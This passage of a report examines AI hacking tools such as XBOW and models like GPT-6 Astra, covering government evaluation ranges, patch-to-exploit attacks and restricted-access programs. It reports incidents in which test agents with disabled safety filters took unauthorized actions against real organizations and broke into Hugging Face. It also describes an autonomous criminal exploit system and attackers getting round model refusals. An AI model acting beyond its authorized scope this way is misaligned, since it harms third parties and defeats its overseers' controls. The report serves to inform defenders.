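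OpenAI's 2026 tests used many agents, long runs and real targets, which makes them more like XBOW's approach than OpenAI's 2025 tests were. XBOW may not have influenced this change. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the cyber capabilities section of the GPT-6 Astra system card mentions XBOW, and OpenAI had recognized the problem of weak scaffolds before XBOW published its GPT-5 results.

### The UK's simulated networks

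The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can attack a whole network, which XBOW's web tests don't measure. Its first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

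| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
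| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A test result can also be too low if the developer keeps improving the model after outsiders have tested it. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions with the same name.

The first two ranges were easy targets in some respects. The Institute gave the models access to the network from the start, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The Institute therefore built harder ranges. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

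GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models built or repaired tools as they went, which the Institute had not seen in its ranges before. The Institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

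The attack on Zero Energy still differed from an attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The Institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring the most a model can do, but the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the public version to do.

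Switching off safeguards can also make the test dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test on 28 July 2026. Agents in the test had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The Institute had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. OpenAI had a similar incident that summer, when agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym offline, which is safer but removes online resources that a real attacker would have.

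## Do tools like XBOW help attackers or defenders more?

Tools like XBOW help whichever side acts first on the vulnerabilities the tools find. In 2026, they seem to have helped defenders more when a software maker could fix a vulnerability and deliver the update quickly, and attackers more when updates were slow to reach users.

Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a vulnerability and prove that it can be exploited, so security researchers call tools like XBOW dual-use. XBOW proves an SQL injection by making the database pause for a few seconds, and a criminal could use the same access to copy the data. The work differs only afterwards, when the defender fixes the software and the attacker breaks in. The offense-defense balance describes whether a new technology helps attackers or defenders more.

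### What each side has in its favor

Defenders can test software before release, when attackers can't reach it yet. XBOW has focused on this kind of testing since it left HackerOne. The owner of a commercial product also has its source code, which outsiders usually lack. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), XBOW called Anthropic's Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits". But anyone can read open-source code, and XBOW's tests of GPT-5.5 suggest that an attacker with a newer model may not need the source code.

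Defenders' greatest advantage is that they can fix vulnerabilities, and once users install a fix, no attacker can exploit that vulnerability against them. Defenders can also learn what attackers are planning. Google Cloud said its Big Sleep agent, working with threat intelligence, helped stop an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly done so.

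XBOW itself has argued that attackers have the advantage. In *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, Ciccone (2026) writes that an attacker "only needs to find one way in", while a defender has to understand everything that is exposed and find as many ways in as possible. Ciccone adds that language models give up easily and may stop after one promising result. That hardly matters to an attacker, but it can give a defender a false sense of security. XBOW sells a product meant to solve this problem, but the point applies to any tool.

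A defender also has to avoid damaging the system under test, while criminals can skip the effort and expense of doing so. In XBOW, a second model checks whether each step is safe, and the platform monitors the target and backs off if the target slows down.

A tool that finds vulnerabilities faster does little to help a company that can't fix them faster. After a test, someone still has to confirm each finding, assign it, fix it and check the fix. Many of XBOW's HackerOne reports were still unresolved in June 2025.

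### Why attackers might gain first and defenders later

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software vulnerabilities, the growing investment can favor attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so most of what an attacker finds is still unpatched. Once both sides search very thoroughly, the defender has already found and fixed nearly everything the attacker could use.

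In a toy model, a program has N vulnerabilities. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one in time with probability d, with all of these events independent. The attacker can use a vulnerability if they find it and the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable vulnerability is then 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ.

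The table uses made-up values and a program with ten vulnerabilities.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Chance of at least one usable vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 49.5% (finds 99%, fixes half) | Above 99% |

When both sides improve together, the attacker's chance rises until each finds half of the vulnerabilities, then falls, slowly at first. The defender is no safer when each side finds 90% of them than when each finds 10%, and only near-complete coverage makes a large difference. In the last row, the defender searches just as well as in the row above, but slow repairs remove almost all of the benefit.

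Larger programs are harder to protect. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities instead of ten, and the defender has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that the defender misses at least one is 63%. There are also usually many attackers and only one defender. If 20 attackers search independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular vulnerability, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 88%.

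The assumption of independence is probably wrong, however, because both sides may use the same models. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced in June that XBOW's product now included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also sells to others. If both sides found the same half of the vulnerabilities, a defender who searched first and fixed what it found would leave the attacker with nothing. Overlap therefore helps defenders only if they find and fix the vulnerabilities before the attacker breaks in.

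The vulnerabilities that attackers and defenders find with these tools overlap only partly. In XBOW's 2025 comparison, a defender using one GPT-5 run would have missed three in ten of the vulnerabilities that an attacker with XBOW's older setup could have found. Repeated runs would probably narrow the gap, at a higher cost.

The model also leaves out new code, which brings new vulnerabilities. A company that tests once may fall behind again with its next release, so XBOW's case for continuous testing is good.

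Security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier applied a similar argument to AI in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). They listed XBOW's first place among the signs that AI agents could now hack. They warned that AI could make rare expertise widely available and give ordinary criminals an outsized advantage, but said defenders might respond by continuously finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Events in 2026 gave some support to both the warning about attackers and the prediction about defenders.

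### Firefox and Linux

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to selected customers on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classified as high severity. Both this article and InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) report that OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, proposed fixes and tests that reproduced the problems, and that Mozilla began fixing the vulnerabilities soon afterwards.

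Firefox is close to an ideal case for defenders. Mozilla controls the code, has a security team to review the reports, and can send updates straight to users. Braun and Kerschbaumer write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla has released new versions more often since September and uses language models to find and fix security bugs.

Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, of which 108 were rated high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). We can't tell from that number how much safer Firefox has become. Mozilla used to group internally found memory bugs under one CVE number and now publishes an advisory for each, so part of any increase comes from this change. We also don't know how many vulnerabilities remain, which seems to matter more than the number fixed, based on the toy model.

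OpenAI's Linux results are more mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. OpenAI also says it sent 304 critical findings to Linux developers with suggested fixes. Working exploits help developers decide what to repair first, but attackers can also use them against computers that haven't been updated.

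### From patch to attack

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals where the vulnerability was. An attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what the developers fixed, and attack computers that still run the old version. Security researchers call such a vulnerability an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October that Mozilla had seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox patches into attacks on older versions.

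In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals automatically turning security patches into exploits. Google's researchers had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely vulnerability, it wrote an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system in real use.

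The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. The discovery therefore shows that such a system was in use but not how well it worked.

Other attackers used open-source tools that automate penetration tests. One used the CAIRN framework during an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. Another used a customized version of PentAGI to scan organizations in Asia between late August and early October. These tools belong to the same broad category as XBOW, but anyone can download and change them. There is no known link between XBOW and any of these attacks, so they are evidence about this type of technology rather than XBOW's product.

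Attackers can now exploit a vulnerability within days of its disclosure. In late August, attackers chained two zero-days in PaperCut's print management servers. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits for them. A campaign tracked by the security company GreyNoise began four days after disclosure and probably used AI-written exploits. It hit hundreds of organizations, and in one case the attackers gained control of the victim's network within minutes. An organization that patches monthly would have been too late.

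Attacks have changed more in speed than in quality. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Google thinks n-days may suit AI better than zero-days because the patch limits how much code the model has to study. For now, that makes patching quickly even more important than searching thoroughly for flaws.

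Defenders also had some luck because many of the attackers' tools were clumsy. Some AI-written exploits failed, and agents running without restrictions left obvious traces, but Google expects attackers to improve. XBOW uses careful commands and health checks to protect its customers, and similar restraint could help a criminal stay hidden.

### The race to patch PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs many websites. Security NEXT reported that its developers released fixes in October 2026 for two serious vulnerabilities that could let an attacker run code on a server. Mozilla can send an update straight to Firefox users, but the people who run PHP websites have to install the fix on their own servers.

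Signs of the problem had appeared in 2024, but fixing it was slow and difficult, and there was confusion before the details became public. US authorities soon warned that attackers were exploiting a PHP vulnerability known as PHP2Shell. Website owners therefore had little time to react, much less than the repair had taken.

Fixes are delayed further when the vulnerable software is built into other products. The PHP vulnerability also affected PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, and the company released corrected versions in stages. The same month, a vulnerability in Brotli, a compression library, required separate updates to Microsoft's .NET, PowerShell and the Windows version of PHP. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to build and test exploits for a critical Brotli vulnerability, while US authorities warned that attackers were already exploiting one.

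According to Matthews, Google said in a statement accompanying its November report that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Google also warned, much as Adkins, Evron and Schneier had a year earlier, that AI could enable criminals with limited technical expertise to carry out attacks.

This evidence is biased because successful attacks make news, while attacks prevented by timely software fixes leave no record. We therefore can't measure the balance between attackers and defenders by comparing reported attacks with vulnerabilities fixed. The 2026 attacks do show that some attackers gained from AI before many defenders could adapt, which fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument.

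### Does restricting access give defenders a head start?

AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start through early access to the strongest models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's program, Daybreak, as more open but still carefully controlled.

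OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally block many security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to state that their work is authorized.

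In OpenAI's tests, the levels differed widely in how often the models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the same model under Daybreak Blue. These rates mostly reflect whether a model complies with a request. GPT-5.6 Sol can build difficult exploits, as XBOW's Chrome project showed, so the restriction depends on refusals and filters that an attacker may find a way around.

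Refusals also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models. A small company without special access may therefore have worse tools than a criminal using a model with no safeguards.

Restricting access to a model also works only until another developer releases a similar one. In April 2026, when only a few organizations could use Mythos Preview, XBOW noted that OpenAI was releasing a seemingly comparable model, GPT-5.5, to the public. Willison (2026) made the same point about the UK AI Security Institute's results. The public version of GPT-5.5 still had safeguards, but Anthropic could no longer limit that level of ability to selected defenders.

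A developer has even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The exploit_agent system used locally hosted models alongside leading commercial ones, so closing its operator's accounts would not necessarily have stopped it. Criminals can also use commercial models without paying for them. Google found some who stole access to paid AI services and sold it. Some broke into companies' cloud accounts to run AI at their victims' expense, sometimes costing them more than $100,000 in a day.

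As good models spread, the software around them, called scaffolding, may matter more. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become what distinguishes dangerous attackers. It cites an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups but had an AI agent coordinate them. A scaffold like XBOW's would also be useful to attackers, and although XBOW can choose its customers, it can't stop others from building something similar.

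Restricting a model can still be worthwhile if defenders use the extra time. A few weeks could be enough to fix a browser, but probably not to update every website that runs PHP. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window," and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, along with training and technical help. Help with repairs may be more valuable than subsidized access. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. OpenAI was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them.
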